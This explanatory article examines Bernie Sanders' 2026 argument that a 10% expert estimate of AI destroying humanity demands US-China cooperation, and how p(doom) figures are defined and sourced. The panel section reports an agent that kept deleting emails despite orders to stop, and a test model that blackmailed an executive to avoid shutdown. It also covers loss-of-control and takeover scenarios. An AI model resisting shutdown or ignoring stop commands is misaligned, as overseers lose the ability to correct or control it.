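# Bernie Sanders' "10% chance" argument for global cooperation on AI, May 2026

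## The Capitol panel and what Sanders said afterwards

Bernie Sanders' "10% chance" argument, which the US senator made in the spring of 2026, is that if experts put the chance of artificial intelligence (AI) destroying humanity at even 10%, countries must work together to prevent it. Sanders came to AI late and is not a technologist, and he told an audience at the US Capitol that he has a hard time running his own television. An independent from Vermont, he ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2016 and 2020 and has spent most of his career on wages, health care and the political power of the very rich.

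Sanders asked the United States and China to collaborate on AI safety. This broke with the view in Washington, as Axios reported in *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, where both parties usually describe AI as a race that the United States must win against China. Sanders made his case at length on 29 April 2026, at a panel of American and Chinese researchers, and he gave the 10% version in early May.

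### Superintelligence, loss of control, existential risk

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans at essentially every mental task. It does not exist yet, so any claim about it is partly a forecast. Present systems beat people at some kinds of work and fail at others. The physicist Max Tegmark, a panellist, used a broader definition that included every job and the skilled control of robots. Another panellist, the AI researcher David Krueger, told the audience that the leading companies hope to build superintelligence within a couple of years by having AI automate AI research. He thought five years was more likely and said he would be surprised if it took twenty.

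Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer does not meet this definition, and neither does a program that ignores an instruction but can still be shut down.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, such as one in which people survive but never regain any say over what happens to them.

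Superintelligence is a technology, loss of control is a situation, and existential catastrophe is an outcome. Each could in principle occur without the next. People might build superintelligence and keep control of it, or lose control of AI systems without suffering great harm. Sanders tends to combine all three, as when he warned on the panel that "the human race could lose control over this technology with catastrophic consequences". That is reasonable in a political speech, but a probability given for the whole sequence depends on each step in it.

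### The panel of 29 April

Sanders held the event at the Capitol on a Wednesday evening and streamed it live under the title *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*. It ran for about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Most of the people in the room were congressional staff and progressive activists, as Responsible Statecraft noted in *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

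Sanders had four guests. Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal. Zeng Yi is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue Lan, a professor of science and technology policy at Tsinghua University, chairs the Chinese government's expert committee on AI governance. Zeng and Xue joined by video from China, where it was seven in the morning on 30 April. Xue's Institute for AI International Governance uses that date for the panel in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

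Critics, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, objected to the guest list before anyone had spoken. Sanders replied, in Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi Jinping, leading scientists from the two countries could too. He said competition between the countries "does not mean that there should not be international cooperation" on safety.

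Sanders opened with familiar worries about AI (lost jobs, lonely teenagers, surveillance, elections), then turned to one he called more frightening, that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". His first question to the panel was whether AI, developed this fast and with so few controls, was a serious danger to humanity, and whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he spoke of a "10 to 20% chance" that it wipes people out. Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, had given that range in interviews. Sanders also cited Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who has said that AI could pose existential risks.

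Broadband Breakfast reported that all four panellists agreed such warnings were not overstated, but the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* shows that only three answered the question. Tegmark said Hinton and Yao were, if anything, sugarcoating it. He put the risk of an end to "civilization as we know it" at "a lot higher than 20%" if development goes ahead completely unregulated. Krueger said higher than 50%, "if we don't do anything". Zeng agreed that the danger was real but gave no number, and said nobody has scientific evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. Sanders instead asked Xue whether the international community had dealt effectively with the threat. Xue said not very, partly because of the "great uncertainty" about what the risks are.

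Two panellists, both on the American side, gave figures, and both figures were estimates of the probability if governments do nothing. Neither man was forecasting what will happen all things considered, and Krueger made the same point later in the evening when he insisted that the future is not written.

#### How control could slip away

Sanders also asked how AI could become independent of human control. Krueger said the systems that worry him are agents, which carry out long tasks without a person approving each step, and which companies say they aim to build. He explained that the field's main plan for controlling such systems is alignment, which means giving them the goals their makers intend, but no one knows how to do that reliably. A highly capable system with a slightly different goal would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not achieve that goal while off.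 Researchers also cannot look inside a system well enough to be sure of spotting such a goal beforehand. Krueger said he had recently asked a workshop full of specialists who thought this problem of looking inside systems was solved, and no one raised a hand.

The panel offered two examples as evidence that this is more than theory. Krueger described a researcher at Meta who asked an AI agent to tidy an inbox. It began deleting all the emails and carried on while she repeatedly typed orders to stop. Tegmark described an experiment in which an AI model was told that it would be shut down at 5 p.m., found in the company's emails that the executive responsible was having an affair, and wrote to him threatening to expose it, though nobody had instructed it to try blackmail. Krueger called the inbox case very low-stakes, and the blackmail took place in a test. The examples make it plausible that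 AI systems can disregard or work against attempts to stop them, but they are far from a situation in which nobody can shut the system down, and they don't support a particular percentage.

Zeng instead said that control fails if people hand over decisions to AI or cannot see when and how to step in, and that the speed of modern systems makes the second failure more likely. He doubted that an AI could ever be mathematically proven 100% safe, and he wanted safety maximised before anyone goes further.

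Zeng also disagreed with Krueger about what would happen after people lost control. Krueger thinks extinction is the most likely result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. He expects people to lose their relevance first, then their power over the future, and finally the basic resources they need to live. He compared them to the species that humans have wiped out, mostly without malice, by taking over their habitat for some project. Zeng drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same comparison. He argued that an AI could be "super evil" or "super altruistic", depending partly on whether people start treating weaker creatures better, because AI learns from human data. The exchange was polite, and press reports mostly ignored it. But two people who agree on every step up to loss of control can still give very different estimates of the risk of catastrophe if they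 disagree about this last step.

The panel included no sceptics, and Tegmark and Krueger had each helped launch one of the public warnings that Sanders read out in his opening speech.

### The two statements of 2023

Tegmark's letter was the one the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. Its signatories, more than a thousand at the time Sanders describes, asked AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the laboratories would not pause, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They gave their reasons as questions about whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away all jobs, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace humans, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation.

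Only the last two questions bear on existential risk. When Sanders read the passage aloud, he added "most importantly" before the question about nonhuman minds, according to the captions on Dailymotion. He also introduced the signatories as leading AI experts "including people like Elon Musk", which is a loose use of "expert", since Musk is known for running companies rather than for research.

The laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

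Krueger's statement was shorter. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sanders relies on it because these executives signed despite having an interest in playing down the dangers of their own product, though some critics suspect them of advertising its power.

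The letter contains a concrete demand and various reasons for it, but extinction is not clearly one of them. The sentence is about extinction, and its only demand is for attention. Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it if they thought 1% was enough to justify placing the risk next to nuclear war. Sanders can fairly cite both documents to show that many informed people took the danger seriously in 2023, but neither contains a probability, so the 10% must come from elsewhere.

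### From "a real chance" to 10%

Sanders had talked about the danger before he put a number on it. In a Senate speech on 25 February 2026, published by GovInfo, he said some very knowledgeable people feared that superintelligent AI could become independent of human control and "pose an existential threat to the human race". In an earlier Wall Street Journal op-ed, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he cited Hinton's warning of "a real chance" that AI could wipe out humanity. He raised the existential threat there as one of several concerns, along with deepfakes, electricity bills and data centres' water use.

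The number came with the panel. In the days before it Sanders posted a long statement on the social network X, which Kashmir Reader reproduced in *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026). The existential threat now took up most of the text. He quoted Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and the most cited living scientist, on "playing with fire", and then Hinton on a "10% to 20% chance". He cited the 2023 open letter and asked what had followed from it:

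- a pause on AI development? No.
- an international treaty? No.
- serious discussion in Congress? No.

The statement ended with the invitation to the panel and a reference to "the need for international cooperation". Sanders used Hinton's range to show how worried a famous scientist is, but did not yet base an argument on it. He did not say how high the probability would have to be before governments should act, or why they should cooperate rather than, say, adopt a national ban.

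At the panel, Sanders began to argue from the danger of AI to the need for countries to coordinate. After reading out the one-sentence statement on extinction, he said that, given such a risk, one might have expected a pause, and a treaty between countries like those on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. But it was Krueger who said what most resembles the later argument. Answering the objection that China would carry on if America stopped, he said that even if you think there is "a 10% chance of extinction in the next 10 years, that's still crazy", and that "we absolutely need to stop it".

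By saying "even if", Krueger was granting a sceptic a much lower figure than his own estimate, which was above 50%, and claiming that his conclusion still held. He had told the audience that most experts surveyed put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. Used this way, 10% is a floor, so the speaker has to show only that the right estimate is at least 10% and that a risk of that size is already too much.

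The next day, Thursday 30 April, Sanders posted again. In the passage Axios quoted, he wrote that he could not understand how anyone could ignore the world's leading AI scientists when they warn that AI "could operate independently of human control — with possible catastrophic results". He gave no figure there, relying instead on the scientists' authority and the words "could" and "possible".

Sanders then made the "10% chance" argument in posts and a video in early May. He reasoned that if experts believe there is even a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity, the countries of the world have to cooperate to prevent that. This is a paraphrase, because a search did not find the exact wording, dates or platforms of the posts and video. Sanders also spoke at a campaign rally in Detroit on 3 May, but that speech is not an obvious source for the argument. Bridge Michigan summarised the speech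 as a call for higher taxes on the wealthy and universal health care, with criticism of the war in Iran.

By then the panel had critics on the left as well as in the administration. On 4 May the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who host a podcast that mocks inflated claims about AI, devoted an episode to it, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), and described Sanders' "descent into doomerism". Sanders did not back off, and on 11 May his *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* addressed what Trump and Xi should agree on.

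### The argument in four premises

The slogan leaves out steps in the argument, and Sanders has not published a full version. He supplied most of the missing steps in his remarks on the panel and in the surrounding weeks.

The claim about experts rests on Hinton's range, of which 10% is the bottom, and on the surveys that Krueger mentioned. Its strength depends on whether "experts" means one laureate, four panellists or a majority of a profession. Sanders uses the word "even" to move from the number to a duty to act, expecting his listeners to find a one in ten chance intolerable when it threatens everyone. These two claims would be enough to justify national regulation, and Sanders has a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt the construction of new AI data centres until federal safeguards exist.

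Sanders' argument for cooperation with China also depends on the claim that no country can remove the danger by itself. He told the panel that losing control of the technology would be bad for China, the United States and every other country. Xue said that if one country is not safe, none is. A shared danger does not quite prove the claim, since a country can sometimes deal alone with a threat that others also face. The worry that Krueger was answering, that one country could stop and another would keep going, supplies the missing step.

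The remaining claim is that cooperation would work and that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. As precedents, Sanders cited Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who found common ground on nuclear war despite deep hostility, and countries that have worked together on pandemics. He said "we can do it on this". Tegmark added that the drawbacks need not be large, because companies facing safety standards would put more of their ingenuity into things like curing cancer. The panel spent less time on this claim than on any of the others, and nobody was there to dispute it.

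Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Experts put the risk that AI destroys humanity at 10% or more.
2. A risk that large, of a loss that great, demands action.
3. No country can remove the risk alone.
4. Cooperation between countries can reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.

Therefore, governments must coordinate to reduce it.

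## What "a 10% chance of human destruction" can mean

Nobody can judge the 10% in the first premise of Sanders' argument without knowing what it is a probability of. "A 10% chance that AI destroys humanity" doesn't specify which event is meant, over what period, under what condition, or what kind of probability it is. Two people who both say 10% can therefore disagree widely about the risk. One person can also give 10%, 7% and 1% without contradicting herself, if each number answers a different version of the question.

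AI researchers informally call such figures p(doom), short for "probability of doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, defines it as someone's subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which generally includes human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation. The journalist Amanda Shendruk uses "doom" for extinction alone in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), and the mathematician Timothy Gowers does the same with the related term "x-risk" in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). A chart of published estimates, Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, carries a warning that the figures are not strictly comparable, because people have different outcomes, periods and conditions in mind.

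### The event

Extinction is the easiest outcome to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as no living member of *Homo sapiens* remaining, so a catastrophe that killed billions of people would not count as extinction if anyone survived. Because people live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, anyone who forecasts extinction has to explain what would kill the survivors of the initial disaster.

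Permanent loss of control means that people never regain control, whether or not anyone dies. If a company lost control of a system for a week and then switched it off, the accident might be terrible, but it would not meet this definition.

Extinction could also happen without any loss of control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all that includes people using AI to build biological weapons. An AI system that helped a terrorist do that might be following its user's instructions exactly.

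Tegmark's phrase at the panel, the end of "civilization as we know it", is the loosest of the three. It requires neither deaths nor permanence, and taken literally it would cover changes that people later welcomed, such as the industrial revolution, which ended civilisation as most farmers knew it. Tegmark clearly meant something worse, since he went on to ask the audience who is in the cages at the Washington zoo. The animals in a zoo are alive, so his image fits permanent loss of control better than extinction. His figure therefore doesn't describe quite the same outcome as Hinton's, which was for AI wiping people out, although he gave it in answer to a question about Hinton's.

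Krueger, describing the surveys, spoke of extinction "or something equivalently bad". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects to a nearly identical phrase by the AI researcher Samuel Marks and asks which outcomes would be similarly bad. The usual candidate is permanent disempowerment, but if the speaker doesn't specify, each listener can assume a different outcome.

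The choice matters because adding outcomes to the list can only raise the probability. If someone gives a 10% chance to permanent loss of control and thinks extinction would follow in half of those cases, her figure for extinction by that route is 5%. If she thinks it would follow in one case out of ten, her figure is 1%. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, separated the two steps in remarks that Axios quoted. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and if that happens "most people could die". He expects loss of control but describes the deaths only as possible, and "most people" need not mean everyone. In a study that Ezra Karger described in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, forecasters also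 answered separate sets of questions about extinction and about the deaths of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years.

### The period

Sanders gave no time period when he quoted Hinton's range at the panel. Krueger gave one of ten years, and the choice of period makes a large difference.

A simple way to compare periods is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If the yearly risk is *r*, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − *r*, and the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A total risk of 10% means that (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.9, so *r* = 1 − 0.9^(1/*n*).

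| Period over which the risk is 10% | Constant yearly risk | Risk in the first ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.05% | 10% |
| 30 years | 0.35% | 3.5% |
| 74 years (2026 to 2100) | 0.14% | 1.4% |

A 10% chance by 2100 therefore means about one-seventh as much risk over the next decade as a 10% chance by 2036. If a yearly risk of 1.05% continued until 2100, the total risk would be about 54%.

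People who worry about superintelligence don't think the risk is constant. It should be close to zero until such a system exists, perhaps very high for a few years after that, and then lower again if people have learned to keep control. Someone who expects superintelligence in the 2030s might therefore give almost the same figure for 2050 as for 2100. The conversion only changes the units. It is useful mainly because, as Globaia notes, industrial safety limits usually apply per year or per event, while p(doom) covers a catastrophe that can happen only once.

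The time period attached to an estimate can also change when the estimate is repeated. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk quoted him correctly but a few lines later described a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". The slip is easy to make because Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic. Coxon had written, in a post reproduced by Fortune (2026), that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Even if "by 2030" means the end of that year, it is little more than four years from September 2026. A 10% chance over that time is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of about 2.4%, more than double what Hubinger's wording implies.

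### The condition

A conditional estimate is a probability that applies only if something else is true. Krueger's and Tegmark's figures, for example, apply only if governments do nothing. Sanders asked the panel about "rapid and uncontrolled development" and used the same words in his statement of 11 May.

To get from a conditional estimate to an overall one, a forecaster also has to say how likely the condition is and what the risk would be without it. Take some invented numbers. Suppose there is a 60% chance that development goes ahead uncontrolled, which carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a 40% chance that governments control it, which brings the risk down to 2%. Then:

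overall risk = (0.60 × 10%) + (0.40 × 2%) = 6% + 0.8% = 6.8%

Someone with these views can truthfully say either 10% or 6.8%. The 10% is more useful for Sanders' purposes because he wants to know what happens if governments don't act. The 6.8% figure already includes a guess about whether they will, so a government that found it reassuring and did nothing would face a 10% risk.

The benefit of cooperation depends on the gap between the 10% risk from uncontrolled development and the 2% risk from controlled development, which the slogan omits. If a treaty cut the chance of uncontrolled development from 60% to 30%, the overall risk would fall from 6.8% to 4.4%. If controlled development carried a 9% risk instead of 2%, the same treaty would lower the overall risk only from 9.6% to 9.3%. Even a wide gap is good evidence for a treaty only if control causes it. Governments may be more likely to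 control AI if the technical problem turns out to be easier or the great powers get on better, and some of the lower risk would then be due to those conditions.

"Uncontrolled" is vague. Sanders uses it to describe companies that governments do not restrain, whereas "loss of control" refers to an AI system escaping restraint. A heavily regulated company could still lose control of its system. Governments might also adopt weak rules, or rules that only some countries enforce, so an estimate of the risk "if we don't do anything" does not establish the risk if they do a little.

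Many estimates also depend on whether anyone builds superintelligence. GDN Online reported that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", so his 10% is about systems that he thinks may come soon. Someone who gives a 50% chance to superintelligence within ten years, and a 20% chance to catastrophe if it arrives, ends up at 10%. So does someone who gives 80% and 12.5%, though the two disagree about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. Evidence that progress was slowing should lower both estimates. But if a breakthrough in alignment halved the danger of superintelligence in the first person's view and didn't change it in the second's, the first estimate would fall to 5% and the second would stay at 10%.

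### The kind of probability

A p(doom) figure is a credence, a probability that expresses how strongly someone believes a claim. A person with a 10% credence in some event is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Engineers can estimate the chance that an aircraft part will fail by counting failures over many flights, but a p(doom) figure is not based on such a count.

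Some events have a historical frequency that forecasters can use in forming a credence. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chance of a major natural pandemic over ten years. There had been four in the past hundred years, or 4% a year, which gives 33.5% over a decade by the formula above. The forecasters' own estimates ranged from 10% to 30%, with a combined figure of 22%. They could start from the historical rate and adjust it using their own judgement, but there is no such rate for extinction by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that none of the substitutes people have tried, such as the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, is informative about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

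This makes the credence easy to misunderstand, though not meaningless. Axios explained that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that most probabilities the public encounters, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from a well-understood procedure. People who hear an expert say 10% reasonably assume that this number does too.

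#### What it would take to be wrong

A forecaster is well calibrated if about one in ten of the events to which she gives a 10% chance happen. Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so a single estimate can be judged only indirectly, by the record of other estimates made in the same way. It deserves some trust if that record is good, and less if such estimates are usually too high or too low.

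One outcome cannot show a credence of 10% in human destruction to be wrong, because the forecaster allowed for both destruction and a 90% chance of survival. Nobody would be left to assess the forecast after destruction, and survival would be only weak evidence against it. Suppose an observer finds two forecasters equally believable, one who puts the chance of destruction at 10% and another who puts it at 1%. Survival was 90% likely on the first view and 99% likely on the second, so once the forecast period has passed, perhaps after decades, the observer's confidence in the 10% view should drop only from 50% to about 48%.

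Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, tests vague predictions by tying them to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. Tetlock is now part of a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of smaller disasters too, from the loss of a thousand lives upwards. People can check some of those forecasts, and a good record on them would be encouraging. But extinction involves further steps, such as the failure of every attempt to recover, and nobody can build up a record of predicting those.

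In December 2026 Sanders said the danger was too serious to ignore even if the experts turned out to be wrong, according to TMZ's *Bernie Sanders Warns A.I. Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026). If "wrong" means that the catastrophe never happens, he has a good point, because experts who say 10% already expect it not to happen. But the experts would also be wrong if they had no good grounds for saying 10% and the evidence supported, say, 0.1%. In that case the first premise of his argument fails, whether or not the catastrophe happens.

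### Survival without power

Would AI have destroyed humanity if, in 2060, several billion people lived in comfort and good health, but AI systems ran the economy and the state and nobody could change those systems or switch them off?

The 2060 scenario plainly doesn't meet the definition of extinction, but it almost certainly fits Tegmark's phrase. It also counts as permanent loss of control if people never regain control, though no one alive in 2060 could be sure of that. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by a given date does not prove that a loss is permanent. They count permanent disempowerment as a possible existential catastrophe even when people are prosperous, but concede that this requires a value judgement about which kinds of influence matter.

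The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He treats the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, but accepts that people can question this. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. He finds this definition hard to make exact and leaves the problem unsolved. If the definition compares only the best futures still open, a wonderful future can count as open even when it is extremely unlikely. Taking likelihood into account requires first estimating how good the future was going to be.

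So two people can agree on how likely each future is and still report different chances of doom. Suppose both give a 30% chance to the comfortable world of 2060 and a 1% chance to extinction. If only one of them counts the comfortable world as doom, that person will report 31% and the other 1%.

Krueger and Tegmark would probably say that this world could not last. Krueger expects people who lose power to end up losing basic resources too, and Tegmark told the panel that when a group has no influence and nobody needs it, "it usually doesn't end well". If they are right, the distinction matters less, because the comfortable world would eventually lead to extinction, possibly after the forecast period ends. Zeng has less reason to expect that, because he thinks a superintelligence could be altruistic.

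Conversely, the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the future might not be lost even if humans go extinct. She considers a future in which another species or artificial intelligence takes humanity's place. From an impartial point of view, she argues, this need not be a catastrophe if the successors also have intelligence and sentience, which she thinks are what made humans special.

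Sanders' listeners would surely call that the destruction of humanity, but most would hesitate to say the same of the comfortable world of 2060. "Destroys humanity" suggests extinction, so an estimate that also covers disempowerment supports the slogan less than it appears to. Sanders could answer that humanity permanently losing its say over the future is bad enough to justify a treaty. Many people would agree, but that is a different argument from one about everyone dying.

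Some wordings settle these matters and others leave them to the listener:

| Question to ask of the figure | A wording that answers it | A wording that leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly happens? | "No human being is left alive" | "Doom", "something equivalently bad" |
| By when? | "Before the end of 2036" | "Soon", or no date |
| If what else is true? | "If someone builds superintelligence and no government restricts it" | "If we carry on like this" |
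| Where does the number come from? | "My own credence, and these are the steps behind it" | "Experts say" |

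## Where the individual experts' figures come from

Geoffrey Hinton was the only expert Sanders quoted at the panel who had given a numerical estimate of the danger. He has given several since 2023, for different events and periods, and has more than once called them guesses.

### Hinton's 10 to 20%

When an interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton in March 2023 to put a number on the risk from AI, he answered "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and settled for "not inconceivable", according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. He left Google that year to speak freely about the risks. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, dates his first figure to the same year. He gave a chance of about 10% that AI would have catastrophic consequences for humanity, which is a broader category than extinction.

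In December 2024, soon after he won the Nobel Prize, Hinton told BBC Radio 4 that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. Macao News (2024) reported that he had raised his estimate from 10% because the technology was developing "much faster" than expected. According to HotHardware's *Godfather Of AI Says Artificial Intelligence Could Destroy Humanity In 30 Years*, he also told the BBC that he knew of very few cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. If the risk were spread evenly over the 30 years, it would come to between 3.5% and 7% in the first ten.

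Krueger told the panel that Hinton personally believes the risk is "more like 50%, a coin flip", and lowers it because of what other experts think. Hinton himself said in a filmed conversation in 2024, "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%", adding that he doesn't say so because other people think it is less. His 10 to 20% figure was an attempt to take account of the opinions of everybody he knew.

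Moving an estimate toward those of well-informed colleagues is sensible, but it means the published figure reflects more than one scientist's reading of the evidence. As a hypothetical example, if Hinton's own estimate were 55% and his colleagues averaged 5%, he would reach 15% by giving his own view one-fifth of the weight and theirs four-fifths. Citing his 15% alongside those colleagues' estimates would then count their opinions twice.

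The event that Hinton's figure describes has also changed. In an April 2025 interview with CBS, he gave the same 10 to 20% as the chance that AI systems "will take over", which need not mean that anyone dies. He called this a "wild guess" and said the true probability is very likely above 1% and very likely below 99%, according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. He probably uses the range loosely, though he may think a takeover would almost always end in extinction, in which case one range could cover both. His figure probably excludes terrorists who use AI to make a weapon, because he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that he talks mainly about AI "getting super smart and deciding it doesn't need us", according to The Singju Post's transcript. He also said in that interview that nobody knows how large that risk is.

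He was blunter with CNN, saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" and giving their "gut feeling". The remark appears in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

By September 2026 Hinton's figure had barely changed, but the period it covered had shrunk to a decade. He told the BBC's Newsnight that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within that time was "not an unreasonable estimate", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) reported. In the same interview, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. He said he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps ten or fewer.

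Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that month that Hinton's number had no basis in science or research, and that a number isn't scientific just because a scientist says it. Hinton replied in an interview with the Guardian. According to 凤凰网, he said he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. He said that if someone told you a car had a 10% chance of rolling over, you wouldn't get in.

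Hinton therefore concedes most of Huang's point. He uses the figure to convey that the danger is serious, and Huang's objection doesn't apply to the claim that the danger is real. But Sanders' first premise is that experts put the risk at 10% or more, and Hinton's account of his number supports only a vaguer claim, that the risk is far too large to dismiss.

Sanders also quoted Yoshua Bengio's remark about playing with fire, which includes no probability. Bengio went on to say that "we still don't know how to make sure the machines won't turn against us", which is a reason to worry but is compatible with a probability of either 2% or 40%.

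### Amodei and Musk

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on the podcast The Logan Bartlett Show in October 2023 that the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" was 10 to 25%. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) also quotes the remark. NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) gave this as a one-in-four chance of AI wiping out humanity, which used only the top of his range and replaced a catastrophe that civilisation might survive with extinction.

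Amodei's 25% figure comes from a summit that Axios held in Washington on 17 September 2025. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reported that he gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mixed outcome, so "badly" must cover a good deal besides extinction. TechRadar took the word to include threats to society and serious misuse of AI.

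Amodei set no deadline or condition for the 25%. He came closer to stating a condition in a January 2026 essay, which, as summarised in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), warned of civilisation-level damage unless people intervene quickly and intelligently. Axios later listed his 25% next to Hinton's range for extinction, as though the two men had been answering the same question.

Axios gives Elon Musk's figure as "around 20%" in one article and "as high as 20%" in another, and neither gives the date or occasion of the estimate or the period it covers. Hinton was talking about AI taking over when he told CBS that he agreed with Musk on 10 to 20%, so Musk may have meant that as well. Without a stated event or any reasoning, the figure shows little more than that Musk is worried. He also owns a company that builds AI systems.

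### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's 10%

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on the first and largest stage of training AI models. The posts had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He said Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but carry on because they believe no one else will act responsibly.

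Coxon gave no probability. He described what his colleagues believe could happen by the end of the decade, and said people in the industry express more fear in private than in public. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that he produced no documents, specific incidents or projects that anyone could shut down. She credited him for giving up his Anthropic shares, which removes one motive for hype. Her objection is fair if his posts are supposed to prove wrongdoing, but as testimony about what people inside the companies think, they received some confirmation within hours.

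Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10%. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reproduces most of his post, including two reasons. The first is that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to have one. The second is that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, is happening faster than the company expected.

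Hubinger's figure is the most precise of the prominent ones. He named the event and the period, made clear that the figure was his personal estimate, and excluded current models. As GDN Online noted, he did not explain how the deaths would happen. He also showed no calculation.

凤凰网 soon credited Hubinger's 10% figure to Coxon. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", which endorses the posts in general but not the 10% figure. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano gave no number, and he was describing a different event over a shorter period than Hubinger's.

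### Tegmark and Krueger

Tegmark told Sanders' audience that he based his figure, well above 20% if development goes ahead unregulated, on a paper he and his colleagues had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The paper concerns how well people could oversee AI systems more capable than their overseers. Such research can help estimate whether people would keep control, but not how likely governments are to regulate AI or what would happen to civilisation after control was lost. Much of Tegmark's figure must therefore be his own judgement.

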